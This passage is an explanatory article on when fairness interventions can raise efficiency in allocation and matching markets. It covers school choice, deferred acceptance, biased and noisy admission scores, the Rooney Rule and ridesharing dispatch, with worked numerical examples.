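# Can fairness and efficiency improve together in allocation systems? Evidence from matching markets

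## What it means for fairness and efficiency to rise together

A matching market pairs people with places, jobs, rides or homes where price alone does not settle who gets what. *Stable matching* (2012), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' public introduction to the work that won Lloyd Shapley and Alvin Roth that year's economics prize, gives two examples. Many schools are not allowed to charge tuition, and paying for a kidney is ruled out on ethical grounds, so somebody has to decide who gets the seat or the organ.

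Until 2003, each applicant to New York City's high schools listed five schools, the schools worked through the lists in three rounds, and an administrative process placed whoever remained. About 30,000 students a year ended up at schools they had never listed. A parent could complain that the system was inefficient because it served students badly overall, or unfair because it served some neighbourhoods worse than others. Many people assume that evening out the results between neighbourhoods worsens the overall match between students and schools. Jingyuan Yang, a management scholar, told George Mason University (2026) that "the standard view is that fairness is a tax on efficiency".

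Efficiency is the total or average benefit an allocation produces, on a stated measure such as match quality or rides served. The equity gap is the difference in average outcome between groups, also on a stated measure, and a smaller gap is more equitable. The choice of measure matters a lot, and it varies between papers. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, measure efficiency in admissions by the average qualification of the admitted students, and equity by the fraction of them who come from the disadvantaged group. *Using Simple Incentives to Improve Two-Sided Fairness in Ridesharing Systems* (2023) instead measures how much an outcome varies across groups of passengers or drivers.

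The baseline is the allocation the system produces before any fairness intervention, and intervention strength is how far an intervention departs from it. *When Is a Cheap Fairness Edit Safe?* (Singh and Prasad, 2026) varies strength from 0, which reproduces the original admissions system exactly, to 1, which applies the paper's edit in full. A sweep runs the same system at many strengths and records efficiency and the equity gap at each. Penalty-only interventions lower the priority of groups doing better than average, while bonus-only interventions raise the priority of groups doing worse than average. Each leaves the priority of all other groups unchanged. The score is what a system ranks people by, and it may misstate their true merit, which is the benefit they would actually produce or receive.

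### Two meanings of "Pareto improvement"

A joint improvement means higher efficiency and a smaller equity gap than the baseline. Some papers call this a Pareto improvement, which can be confusing because economists normally use that term for a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

A change can raise total benefit and narrow the gap between groups without being a Pareto improvement, which makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Suppose two students, Ana and Ben, belong to different groups. Ana would get 10 units of benefit from North High and 9 from South High, while Ben would get 8 from North and 4 from South. The baseline sends Ana to North and Ben to South, for a total of 14 and a gap of 6. Swapping them raises the total to 17 and cuts the gap to 1, but leaves Ana worse off. A Pareto improvement can also widen the gap. If both students keep their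 baseline places and North opens a laboratory that only Ana will use, her benefit there rises from 10 to 12. Nobody loses, but the gap grows from 6 to 8.

People in Ana's position can stop a reform, even if her one unit looks minor beside Ben's four. *The Price of Fairness*, by Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, describes air-traffic proposals that could have dramatically cut the airline industry's delay costs. Most were not adopted, ostensibly because some airlines stood to lose relative to the status quo.

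An intermediate standard is to evaluate each group separately. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2024) calls an algorithm improvable if another permissible algorithm is more accurate for every group and less unfair. The swap between Ana and Ben would fail this test because Ana's group loses.

Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, show that narrowing the gap in errors between two groups sometimes means larger errors for both. They find that fairness can justify such a change only if the available information favors one group so strongly that even the algorithm that is best for the other group serves the favored group at least as well. This could happen if hospitals keep more accurate medical records for rich patients than for poor ones. At the level of individuals, *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2019) finds that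 fairness constraints on a classifier often select an outcome that is worse for some people and better for nobody than an available alternative.

### Why an optimal baseline leaves no room

If the baseline allocation is already the most efficient feasible one, no intervention can raise efficiency, because an intervention can only select from the same set of feasible allocations. Likewise, if the baseline already has the smallest feasible equity gap, no intervention can narrow it. Fairness and efficiency can therefore improve together only if the baseline falls short on both.

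The argument is valid, so its conclusion can fail only if one of its assumptions does. It assumes that *E* is the measure by which people judge the outcome, but a college that maximises the average test score of its entering class may not have maximised how much its students learn. It also assumes that *F* contains every outcome the intervention could bring about, which is false if, for example, a fairer system attracts applicants who would otherwise have stayed away.

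In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's model of admissions, whether fairness and efficiency can rise together depends on the baseline, meaning how the college already ranks applicants. If it ranks them by their true qualifications, it admits the most qualified class possible at every admission rate, and no fairness rule can raise efficiency. But the college might simplify, for example by ignoring essays, and give everyone in a broad category the category's average score. If a category contains a disadvantaged applicant with a true value of 9 and two advantaged applicants with values of 6 and 3, the college treats all three as 6s. Ranking the disadvantaged applicant by her true value instead makes the class stronger and raises the disadvantaged group's share of it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a simplified rule always allows some change of this kind, because either a category contains disadvantaged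 applicants who are better than its average or one contains advantaged applicants who are worse. The resulting rule does at least as well on both measures at every admission rate and strictly better at some rate. The proof assumes that group membership has no bearing on qualification once the college knows an applicant's full record, and that fewer disadvantaged applicants have strong records.

Simplification is one way for a score to go wrong, and baselines can fall short for other reasons too:

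- The score may misstate true merit, as in Liang and colleagues' example of richer students whose access to test preparation lifts their scores above those of equally able classmates.
- The optimisation may be short-sighted, so that the best allocation today leaves less to allocate tomorrow.
- People may crowd into the same few options, a problem of congestion that Roth (2007), in *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms*, counts among the things a marketplace must handle to work well.
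- Behaviour may respond to the rules, as in New York before 2003, where schools favoured applicants who ranked them first and students with little hope of their favourite school did better to name a realistic one.

*Fairness as an Investment* (2026) proves a small theorem about short-sightedness in running a virtual power plant, a pool of electricity consumers whose flexible demand an operator can call on. Suppose the operator makes the same total use of the pool but spreads it more evenly. If the function that carries each consumer's state from one period to the next rises but flattens out, so that a consumer who participates little responds more to one extra unit than a consumer who already participates a lot, total expected availability in the next period goes up. An operator who maximises each period separately misses this gain. If the function is a straight line, the total stays the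 same.

Fairness and efficiency can improve together only if there is a shortfall, but a shortfall does not guarantee that they will. For example, North's locked laboratory was a waste, but opening it helped only the student who was already ahead.

Auerbach and colleagues built a statistical test for whether an existing system could be made both fairer and more efficient. The analyst uses one part of the data to search for a better algorithm and another part to check whether its gains are larger than chance would produce. Repeating this over several random splits and taking the median result makes it harder to cherry-pick a favourable split. They applied the test to an algorithm that a hospital used to enrol patients in a high-intensity care programme, and rejected the hypothesis that accuracy and fairness could not improve together. They found that large gains in fairness were possible without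 giving up accuracy, but could not establish that large gains in accuracy were possible without giving up fairness.

### Deferred acceptance and stability

Many matching markets use deferred acceptance, the procedure in Gale and Shapley's *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (2013), a reprint of their 1962 article. Every student applies to her first choice. Each school provisionally holds the best applicants it has places for and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to their next choice, and each school again keeps the best from among the newcomers and the students it already holds. This repeats until no rejected student has anywhere left to apply, and the schools then admit the students they are holding.

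Here is an example from Roth, with students and schools in place of his men and women. Each school has one place.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Lake | Hill | Park |
| Eli | Hill | Lake | Park |
| Farah | Hill | Lake | Park |
| Hill School | Dana | Eli | Farah |
| Lake School | Farah | Dana | Eli |
| Park School | Dana | Eli | Farah |

Dana applies to Lake, while Eli and Farah both apply to Hill. Hill holds Eli and rejects Farah. Farah then applies to Lake, which prefers her to Dana and rejects Dana. Dana applies to Hill, which prefers her to Eli and rejects Eli. Eli applies to Lake, is rejected again, and ends up at Park. The final matching is Dana at Hill, Farah at Lake and Eli at Park.

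This matching is stable, meaning that no student and school would both rather have each other than what they got. Eli would prefer Hill, for instance, but Hill has Dana and ranks her higher. Much of the school-choice literature calls this property fairness, or a large part of it. In *A New Relaxation of Fairness in Two-Sided Matching Respecting Acquaintance Relationships*, Takeshima, Kimura and colleagues (2025) call a student's envy justified if she prefers another student's school and that school ranks her above that student, and they call a matching fair if nobody has justified envy. This definition takes the schools' rankings as given and doesn't compare groups, so a matching can be free of justified envy and still have a large equity gap between groups.

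Gale and Shapley proved that the procedure always reaches a stable matching, and that every applicant does at least as well in it as in any other stable matching. The result can still be inefficient for the applicants. If Dana and Farah traded places, each would have her first choice and Eli would still be at Park. Nobody would be worse off, but Eli would have justified envy of Farah, since Hill ranks him above her. His application to Hill gained him nothing, but it set off the rejections that kept Dana and Farah from their first choices.

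*The Large and Likely Inefficiency of Stable Matching Mechanisms* (2024) shows that as a market grows, nearly every student could do better than under deferred acceptance through trades of this kind. But the trades also have a drawback. *Singleton-Attainability and Transparent Access in Matching* (2026) gives an example in which two well-known procedures that include such trades assign a student to a school only because she also listed one she liked less. If she had left the less-preferred school off her list, she would not have been assigned to any school.

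Chains like Eli's also make the outcome very sensitive to scores. If a small penalty on Eli's score puts him just below Farah in Hill's ranking, Hill rejects him at once, he goes to Park as before, and Dana and Farah both keep their first choices. Singh and Prasad give this kind of jump as the reason ordinary smoothness arguments do not apply to deferred acceptance. The penalty hurts nobody, but if Eli belongs to one group and the two girls to another, it is not a joint improvement, because the girls' average improves from second choice to first while Eli stays at his third, which doubles the gap between the groups.

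### The price of fairness

The price of fairness is the share of the best achievable efficiency that a fairness requirement gives up. Cao, Ding and Granot (2023), in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, follow Bertsimas and colleagues in defining it as

price of fairness = 1 − (total benefit of the fair allocation ÷ highest achievable total benefit).

If the best allocation yields a total benefit of 100 and the fair one yields 90, fairness reduces the benefit by 10%. Kidney transplantation is one example. In 2021, 43,617 new patients joined the waiting list and surgeons performed 25,490 transplants. A policy that maximised total quality-adjusted life-years could put patient groups with less to gain at a disadvantage, and correcting for that may reduce the total.

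How much efficiency a fair allocation can lose depends on how much people differ in what they could gain. One common rule, proportional fairness, picks the allocation with the largest product of everyone's benefits. Cao and colleagues prove that for two people whose best possible gains are equal, this rule lowers efficiency by at most 6.7%. With many people whose best possible gains are unequal, the worst-case loss approaches 100%, and the bound is highest when one person could gain a great deal and everyone else very little. These figures are upper limits, so the loss in actual systems such as online advertising or refugee placement needs to be measured case by case.

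Some papers invert the fraction. *The Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (2019) divides the highest total by the highest total among fair allocations and takes the worst case, so a 10% loss appears as about 1.11 and a value of 1 means that fairness does not reduce the total. Fairness causes no loss in one of Gale and Shapley's examples, which has three men and three women. One stable matching gives every man his first choice and every woman her last, and another gives all six their second choice. The ranks add up to 12 in both matchings, so the second removes the difference between the two sides without changing the total.

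The price of fairness can never be negative, because it compares a fair allocation with the most efficient one possible. Fairness and efficiency can still rise together when the price is positive. Suppose the highest achievable total is 100, the baseline total is 80 and a fair allocation has a total of 90. The price of fairness is 10%, but moving from the baseline to the fair allocation raises efficiency by 12.5%.

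### Counting joint improvements across a sweep

The joint-improvement share is the fraction of settings tested in a sweep that are joint improvements. If a researcher tries ten strengths and four beat the baseline on both measures, the share is 40%.

That figure depends heavily on which strengths the researcher tests. Suppose a penalty improves fairness and efficiency together at every strength above zero up to 0.3, and at none beyond. For this same system, testing 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0 gives a share of 3 in 10, testing in steps of 0.05 up to 0.5 gives 6 in 10, and testing 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 gives 3 in 4. Logarithmic spacing, as in the last example, is common. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) varies a penalty weight over a logarithmic grid from a millionth to about 0.3, which places most of the tests very near zero. An operator who can measure the results and choose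 the strength needs only one good setting, so the share is also not the operator's chance of success.

The share is also easily confused with the number of Pareto-efficient settings, which *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) reports. A setting is Pareto-efficient there if no other tested setting beats it on one measure while at least matching it on the other. The strongest penalty in a sweep can therefore be Pareto-efficient because it is the fairest, however much accuracy it loses, so a Pareto-efficient setting need not be a joint improvement. The number also depends on how accuracy is measured. On one dataset for predicting survival, three settings were Pareto-efficient under a measure of how well the model orders people by risk, but only one was under a measure of error in its predicted probabilities.

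### Equity, equality and "symbiosis"

Research on distributive justice also uses the word "equity" in another sense. In *Fairness-Efficiency Symbiosis*, Rea and Chen (2026) say that equity means outcomes in proportion to people's merit or needs, while equality means the same outcome for all. By those definitions, the equity gap measures equality between groups. In *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026), equity means that each person receives at least what they need, and strict equity means that they receive exactly that amount, as with a child care subsidy that covers each family's costs and no more.

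Equity and equality can conflict. Rea, Froehle and colleagues (2021), in *Unequal but Fair*, scheduled emergency physicians across several departments, weighting each physician's preferences according to equity. The schedule substantially cut the time physicians spent at locations they did not prefer. Although the outcomes were deliberately unequal, surveys before and after showed that physicians found the process fairer.

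Rea and Chen start from the contrast between theory, much of which concerns worst-case trade-offs, and growing evidence that the trade-off is often avoidable in practice. They use "symbiosis" for cases where fairness and efficiency improve together. They conclude that it can occur when an allocation moves towards equity or equality from a "principled" starting point, such as one that is inefficient, equitable or equal. These examples do not include an efficient starting point, since an allocation that is already as efficient as possible cannot become more so. Whether equity or equality is the more efficient target depends on the initial allocation and on the correlation between equity and efficiency. Rea and Chen offer their formulas as a quick diagnostic for organisations that lack the resources to map every possible trade-off.

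A linear case, much simpler than most real allocations, is enough to see why the correlation matters. Let *B* units be available, let person *i* gain *v* per unit, and let *m* be that person's merit. Equality gives everyone the same number of units, and equity gives units in proportion to *m*. The total benefit under equity minus the total under equality then works out as

*B* × Cov(*v*, *m*) ÷ (average *m*),

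where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when people with more merit also gain more per unit. Take 12 units and two people with merits of 3 and 1. If they gain 2 and 1 per unit, an equal split produces 18 and an equitable one 21. If the gains per unit are the other way round, the equitable split produces only 15. So moving from equality towards equity raises efficiency in the first case, and moving from equity towards equality raises it in the second. The first move also takes the two people from 6 units each to 9 and 3. If they stand for two groups and units received are the outcome, the gap has opened up, and what counts as symbiosis on the equity standard is no joint improvement.

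*Fairness-aware design of nudging policies under stochasticity and prejudices* (2026) compares the two standards in a simulation where a planner spends resources on persuading reluctant people to adopt something. Without a fairness goal, the best policy already gave disadvantaged people stronger early help. Adding an equity goal kept that targeting, while adding an equality goal evened out the help and led fewer people to adopt.

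## Choosing applicants from biased scores

Suppose a college has four seats and eight applicants, four from group A and four from group B. It admits the applicants with the highest scores.

| | Best | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A's scores | 110 | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| Group B's scores | 85 | 75 | 65 | 55 |

The baseline admits three applicants from A and one from B. The admission rates are 75% and 25%, so the equity gap is 50 percentage points. Efficiency is the total true merit of the four admitted applicants. Whether a penalty on group A can raise efficiency depends on how accurate the scores are, and the college can't determine their accuracy from the scores alone.

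### The same scores in two worlds

In World 1, coaching has inflated every score in group A by 20 points, while group B's scores are accurate. The true merits in A are therefore 90, 80, 70 and 60, and the baseline class has a total merit of 90 + 80 + 70 + 85 = 325. In World 2, all eight scores are accurate, and the same class has a total merit of 385. The table shows what happens in each world as the college subtracts more points from group A's scores.

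| Penalty on A | Admitted from A and B | Gap in admission rates | Merit in World 1 | Merit in World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 3 and 1 | 50 points, A ahead | 325 | 385 |
| 10 | 3 and 1 | 50 points, A ahead | 325 | 385 |
| 20 or 30 | 2 and 2 | 0 | 330 | 370 |
| 40 or 50 | 1 and 3 | 50 points, B ahead | 315 | 335 |
| 60 | 0 and 4 | 100 points, B ahead | 280 | 280 |

Each change in the table comes from swapping one applicant for another. A penalty of 10 is too small to change who gets in. Once the penalty passes 15, B's second applicant, who scored 75, overtakes A's third, who scored 90. In World 1 their true merits are 75 and 70, so the total rises by 5. Past 35, B's third applicant overtakes A's second, which lowers the total by 15. Past 55, B's fourth overtakes A's best, which lowers it by another 35.

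In World 1, two of the six penalty strengths, 20 and 30, are joint improvements. The penalty of 20 exactly cancels the inflation and admits the four applicants with the highest true merit. The penalty of 30 overcorrects and puts some applicants in the wrong order, but the same four still get in. Penalties of 40 and 50 leave the gap as wide as before, with B now ahead, and also lower merit. A researcher who tested penalties only up to 30 would find joint improvements at two of three strengths.

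In World 2, none of the six penalty strengths is a joint improvement. A penalty of 20 closes the gap, as it did in World 1, but total merit falls from 385 to 370 because the college replaces an applicant whose true merit is 90 with one whose true merit is 75.

The college sees the same eight numbers in both worlds. The baseline class, the equity gap and the effect of each penalty on who gets in are also the same, so the college can't work out from the scores which world it is in. It needs independent evidence of merit, such as how admitted students do in their courses. The student from A who got in with a 90 would do worse than the student from B who got in with an 85 in World 1, but better in World 2. This comparison is only useful if course grades don't favour group A in the same way as the admission scores.

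New York City's specialized high schools are a real example of this problem. By law, they admit students based only on one test, the SHSAT. Faenza, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing the Filtering Effect in Public School Admissions*, compared the 2016–17 scores of students whom the city classes as disadvantaged, mostly on economic criteria, with everyone else's. The two distributions closely match if one adds 49 points to every disadvantaged student's score or divides those scores by 0.88.

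Faenza and colleagues treat this shift as bias, meaning that the test understates what disadvantaged students could do. They acknowledge that its causes are unknown and contested, and they rely on research that attributes such gaps to disadvantage rather than innate ability. But even if innate ability is the same in both groups, whether the scores are biased depends on what counts as merit. If merit is innate ability, the test understates it for disadvantaged students, and New York resembles World 1. The scores may be accurate, as in World 2, if merit is how well a student would cope with the school's courses next autumn. Faenza and colleagues warn that boosting students at admission does not prepare them to do well afterwards, and they propose vouchers for tutoring before the test instead. The size of the correction also depends on the form of the bias, since a student who scored 500 would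 get 549 if 49 points were added but 568 if the score were divided by 0.88.

### Penalties, bonuses and equal admission rates

With two groups, a penalty on group A and an equal bonus for group B produce the same ranking. After a penalty of *p*, an applicant from A with score *a* ranks above an applicant from B with score *b* if *a* − *p* > *b*. After a bonus of *p*, the condition is *a* > *b* + *p*, which is equivalent. Neither policy changes the order within a group. A college that fills every seat would therefore admit the same class whether it took 20 points from group A or gave 20 points to group B.

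The penalty and the bonus are no longer equivalent when there is a third group. Suppose a ninth applicant, from group C, has a score of 82.5, the average of the other eight. If the college defines "doing well" by average score, C is neither above nor below average, so neither policy changes its score. With a penalty of 20 on A, the college admits two applicants from A, one from B and the one from C. With a bonus of 20 for B, it admits two from A and two from B.

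Whether the bonus or the penalty is better depends on whose scores are wrong. If A's scores are 20 points too high and the others are accurate, total merit is 337.5 with the penalty, 330 with the bonus and 325 with the baseline. If instead B's scores are 20 points too low and the others are accurate, total merit is 397.5 with the penalty, 410 with the bonus and 405 with the baseline. The penalty does harm in the second case because it also lowers A relative to C, when their scores were already accurate. A penalty-only intervention works best when the groups doing well have inflated scores.

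A penalty on A is also no longer equivalent to an equal bonus for B if the college can leave seats empty. In the original example with eight applicants, if the college rejects anyone whose adjusted score is below 80, a penalty of 20 on A leaves only three eligible applicants, with adjusted scores of 90, 85 and 80, and one seat stays empty. With a bonus of 20 for B instead, the college fills all four seats.

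A college that doesn't know the size of the inflation could admit the same fraction of each group instead of applying penalties. In World 1 it would admit two from each, for a total of 330, and would choose the same four people whether the inflation were 5 points or 50. An error that shifts or rescales a whole group's scores doesn't change the order within the group, so the college still finds the best applicants in each. If merit also has the same distribution in both groups, taking the top half of each admits everyone above the same level of merit. *Centralized Selection with Preferences in the Presence of Biases* (Celis, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier proofs that proportional selection raises true merit in this way when there is a single institution, though the result doesn't hold for several colleges.

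Equal rates do not solve the problem of the two worlds. With equal rates, the college no longer needs to know how large the bias is, but it needs to know that the groups are alike in merit. In World 2 the groups differ in merit, and equal rates lower total merit by 15.

### When a reserved place raises quality

Employers who interview only two or three people often reserve a place on the shortlist for a candidate from an underrepresented group. The best-known example is the Rooney Rule, which the National Football League (NFL) adopted in 2002. It required teams hiring a head coach to interview at least one minority candidate. Companies including Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft later adopted versions of it. Supporters argue that the rule counteracts bias, while critics reply that a shortlist of only majority candidates may contain the strongest people.

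Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, work out when each side is right. Their model has *n* majority applicants and α*n* minority applicants, where α is at most 1. Each applicant has a potential, meaning future performance in the job, and in both groups the chance that it exceeds *t* is

*t*^−(1+δ), for *t* of at least 1 and some δ above 0.

This is a power law, in which a few people have far more potential than everyone else, much as a few scientists have far more citations than the rest. The smaller δ is, the further ahead the best people are. The committee judges majority applicants correctly but divides the potential of every minority applicant by a bias factor β greater than 1. It then shortlists the *k* applicants it rates highest. Efficiency is the total potential of the people on the shortlist.

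The reserved place matters only when the committee would otherwise have picked *k* majority applicants. The committee must then replace the weakest of them with the best minority applicant. This raises expected quality if she is better on average than the person she replaces, *given that the committee ranked her lower*. She may have ranked lower because of the bias or because she is weaker.

The calculation is simplest when the bias is infinite, so that the committee ranks every majority applicant above every minority applicant. Let *k* be 2, and let *z* be the expected potential of the best majority applicant. The second-best majority applicant then has an expected potential of *z* × δ/(1+δ), and the best minority applicant has one of *z* × α^(1/(1+δ)). The reserved place therefore raises expected quality exactly when

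α > (δ/(1+δ))^(1+δ).

With δ = 1, the second-best majority applicant is on average half as good as the best. Reserving a place then improves the shortlist if α > 1/4, meaning there are more than 25 minority applicants for every 100 majority applicants. With δ = 0.1, seven or eight are enough. A group this small can supply one of the two finalists because the rule keeps the best majority applicant on the shortlist. The best minority applicant only has to be better than the second-best majority applicant, who in a power law is often far behind the best.

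When the bias is finite, write *s* for δ/(1+δ) and *c* for α ÷ β^(1+δ). For two finalists and a large pool, Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the reserved place raises expected quality if and only if φ₂ > 1, where

φ₂ = α^(1−s) × (1+c)^(1+s) × [1 − (c/(1+c))^s × (1 + s/(1+c))] ÷ s.

They also prove that φ₂ rises with β. So for a given α and δ, either there is a level of bias above which the rule helps and below which it hurts, or the rule never helps. Setting δ = 1 gives these thresholds:

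| Minority applicants per 100 majority applicants | Bias factor above which the rule raises expected quality |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.85 |
| 50 | 2.9 |
| 30 | 8.9 |
| 25 or fewer | none |

These conditions are hard to meet. Even with equal numbers in both groups, the reserved place raises expected quality only if the committee undervalues minority applicants by almost half. If the bias is milder, a minority applicant who gets in through the reserved place is on average weaker than the person she replaces, so the reserved place lowers expected quality, as critics claim.

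A longer shortlist makes the conditions easier to meet. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that if the rule helps with *k* finalists, it also helps with *k* + 1. Under infinite bias and δ = 1, going from two finalists to three lowers the minimum from 25 minority applicants per 100 to about 14, because the third-best majority applicant is easier to beat than the second-best.

An improvement on average can still mean a worse shortlist in most searches. When the rule changes the shortlist, the chance that it changes it for the better is approximately

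1 − [(1 + c)/(1 + α)]^k.

With 30 minority applicants per 100, a bias factor of 10, δ = 1 and two finalists, φ₂ is just above 1, so the rule raises expected quality slightly. It improves the shortlist only about 40% of the time and makes it a little worse the rest of the time, but the occasional outstanding candidate more than makes up for those losses. An employer who judged the rule by its first few searches could easily and wrongly conclude that it lowers quality.

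The results also depend on the assumptions about merit. If δ falls from 1 to 0.5 in this example, the rule lowers expected quality. Applicants then differ so widely that even dividing by 10 changes the ranking less often, and a low ranking is more likely to be deserved. Kleinberg and Raghavan also examine merit with an upper limit, as in a job where performance can only be so good. With two finalists and equally large groups, they prove that the reserved place always raises expected quality once the pool is big enough, provided that the bias makes even the best minority applicants look clearly worse than the limit. In a big pool, the best people in both groups are close to the limit, so a small bias can keep every minority applicant from becoming a finalist, even though the best of them is on average better than the majority's second-best. The proof does not give the required pool size.

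The most important assumption is that potential has the same distribution in both groups. Kleinberg and Raghavan chose it partly because they think differences between groups are often small compared with the effects of bias. If the minority applicants really are weaker on average, as in World 2, the thresholds in the table are too low. The model also covers only the shortlist, not whom the employer hires from it.

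*The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias in the Long Term* (2020) reports that the NFL raised its minimum to two minority candidates in 2020. The paper considers the hope that panels will become less biased over time as they meet more minority candidates. If they do, their bias could eventually fall below the threshold. The rule would then change fewer shortlists, but it would make the ones it changed worse on average.

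### Scores that are noisier for one group

A test can be right on average for both groups and still be less reliable for one of them. Recruiters may find it easier to judge applicants from schools in their own country than applicants from abroad, for example. Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020), in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, call this implicit variance, because decision-makers are often unaware of it. In their model,

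score = true merit + random error,

where the error averages zero in both groups but has a larger standard deviation, σ, in one of them. True merit follows the same normal distribution in both groups, with mean μ and standard deviation η.

An extreme score in the noisy group is often a matter of luck, so the best estimate of an applicant's merit lies closer to the average than her score does:

expected merit = μ + [η² ÷ (η² + σ²)] × (score − μ).

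Suppose merit averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10. The test measures merit exactly for one group but adds an error with a standard deviation of 10 for the other. An applicant from the group measured with error who scores 120 then has an expected merit of 110. By score, she ranks above an applicant from the other group who scores 115, although his merit is 115.

Suppose the two groups are the same size and the college admits 10% of all applicants. It could use the same cutoff for everyone, set cutoffs that give both groups the same admission rate, or admit the applicants with the highest expected merit. The formulas give the following results.

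| | Cutoff, noisy group | Cutoff, exact group | Admission rate, noisy group | Admission rate, exact group | Average merit of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cutoff | 115.4 | 115.4 | 13.8% | 6.2% | 113.9 |
| Equal rates | 118.1 | 112.8 | 10% | 10% | 115.0 |
| Highest expected merit | 121.8 | 110.9 | 6.2% | 13.8% | 115.3 |

Moving from the same cutoff to equal rates improves both fairness and efficiency. It closes the gap in admission rates and raises average merit by 1.1 points.

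Emelianov and colleagues prove that this holds for any two noise levels and for any fraction admitted except exactly one half, where a single cutoff already gives equal rates. When the college admits fewer than half of the applicants, a single cutoff takes more of the noisy group than equal rates would, and the best possible rule takes fewer. Equal rates therefore lie between the single cutoff and the optimum. Average merit, as a function of how many people the college takes from the noisy group, has a single peak at the optimum, so moving from the single cutoff towards equal rates raises it. When the college admits more than half, the same argument applies with the directions reversed. The single cutoff then takes too few of the noisy group, because random error also produces very low scores, and the best possible rule takes more than equal rates would.

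The same argument covers weaker rules. American guidelines on employee selection include a four-fifths rule, under which the selection rate for the underrepresented group should be at least 80% of the rate for the other. Emelianov and colleagues let the required ratio vary from 0 (no intervention) to 1 (equal rates). They prove that average merit never falls below the baseline and is highest at 1. In the example above, the baseline ratio is 6.2 ÷ 13.8, or about 0.45. Raising the required ratio in steps of 0.1 would therefore change nothing up to 0.4 and produce a joint improvement at each of the six settings from 0.5 to 1.0. Unlike the penalty in World 1, this intervention can't overshoot, because it stops at equal rates.

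The joint improvement in the table takes places away from the noisy group. That group may well be a minority with which the employer has little experience, in which case equal rates would mean hiring fewer minority applicants. Emelianov, Gast and colleagues regard this as counterintuitive in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance* (2021), but argue that such an employer probably does not use a single cutoff. An employer that knows its information about a group is poor will discount that group's high scores, as in the last row of the table. From that baseline, equal rates raise the noisy group's admission rate from 6.2% to 10% but lower average merit from 115.3 to 115.0. No fairness rule could raise average merit, because the employer already makes the best use of its information.

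They also prove a limit on this loss. Let *p* be the noisy group's share of applicants, and let ν be the standard deviation of its scores divided by that of the other group's scores. If the employer selects at most half of the applicants and average merit is not negative, then

best average merit ÷ average merit under equal rates ≤ 1 + *p*(ν − 1) ÷ [*p* + (1 − *p*)ν].

By this bound, the best rule in the example does at most 17% better than equal rates. It actually does 0.3% better. If the noisy group is a minority, the best rule can do at most twice as well as equal rates, however bad the noise.

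The guarantee that equal rates beat a single cutoff does not survive every change to the model:

- **Merit that does not follow a normal distribution.** In simulations with three other distributions, Emelianov and colleagues found that equal rates sometimes lowered merit, but never by more than 0.1%, while the largest gain was 60%.
- **Bias as well as noise.** Suppose that merit has a standard deviation of 1, the errors have standard deviations of 3 and 0.2, and the scores of the noisier group are also 1 point too low. If the college admits between about 32% and 50% of applicants, the guarantee no longer holds, and at around 40% equal rates lower merit. The bias has already pushed the noisier group's admission rate below the other's, which is also what the best rule would do, and equalising the rates undoes this accidental correction.
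- **Groups that differ in merit.** The 2020 paper used the results of 384,977 candidates in India's 2009 engineering entrance exam, treated the real grades as true merit and added artificial noise. When the noise was much larger for women than for men, equal rates raised merit by up to around 30%. When the noise was similar, equal rates lowered merit by around 2% if few candidates got in, because more men than women had very high grades.

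Equal selection rates can have mixed effects when there is a second round of selection. Suppose an employer draws up a shortlist from noisy scores, learns the candidates' true merit at interview and then hires the best. Emelianov and colleagues prove that shortlisting each group at the same rate raises the merit of those hired if the shortlist is only slightly longer than the number of jobs, or if it includes more than half of all applicants. For shortlists between these lengths, equal rates can lower merit. In their simulations, the losses were at most 2%, while the gains were as high as 40%. Equal shortlisting rates can also widen the gap in final hiring rates. This is probably because more of the shortlisted candidates from the group with noisier scores got there by luck and fail at the interview, so that group needs more places on the shortlist to get the same share of the jobs.

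### Merit that responds to the rewards

All of these models treat merit as fixed before selection starts. Emelianov, Gast and Loiseau (2022), in *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates*, point out that research on unequal noise has ignored candidates who adapt to the selection rule. Celis, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection*, model candidates who decide how hard to work by weighing the effort against the value of winning a place. The institution selects purely on merit, which it observes without error, and both groups have the same distribution of initial ability. But one group expects less benefit from winning a place, for instance because its members earn less in the same jobs, so they put in less effort and win fewer places.

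Such a college is in World 2, because its scores are accurate and penalizing the group that is ahead would lower the merit of this year's class. But in the model, the difference in merit between the groups disappears if both expect the same reward from a place.

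## Ridesharing: bonuses for under-served areas and penalties for well-served ones

Unlike a college, which admits one class a year, a ridesharing company matches vehicles with passengers every minute or so, and each match determines where a vehicle will be when the next requests arrive. Software that tries to serve as many passengers as possible may concentrate vehicles downtown, where requests are frequent, and leave other areas with worse service. Kumar (2025), in *Towards Fair Sequential Resource Allocation*, warns that this could become a feedback loop, because people in a badly served area may make fewer requests, which reduces service there further.

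The dispatcher, the software that assigns rides, works in rounds. In each round, it collects the latest requests and lists the trips each vehicle could make, including trips that combine several passengers. It scores each pairing of a vehicle and a trip by adding the value of the rides served now to an estimate of what the vehicle can earn afterwards from where the trip ends. It then chooses the set of pairings with the highest total score, with at most one trip per vehicle and one vehicle per request.

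Giving each vehicle its favourite request in turn would not achieve this. Suppose vehicle 1 scores 1.3 with request P and 1.2 with request Q, while vehicle 2 scores 1.2 with P and 0.7 with Q. If vehicle 1 takes P, vehicle 2 is left with Q and the total is 2.0, whereas swapping the requests gives 2.4. Here and in the examples below, scores are relative to leaving the vehicle free, so refusing every request scores zero.

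### The Simple Incentives rule

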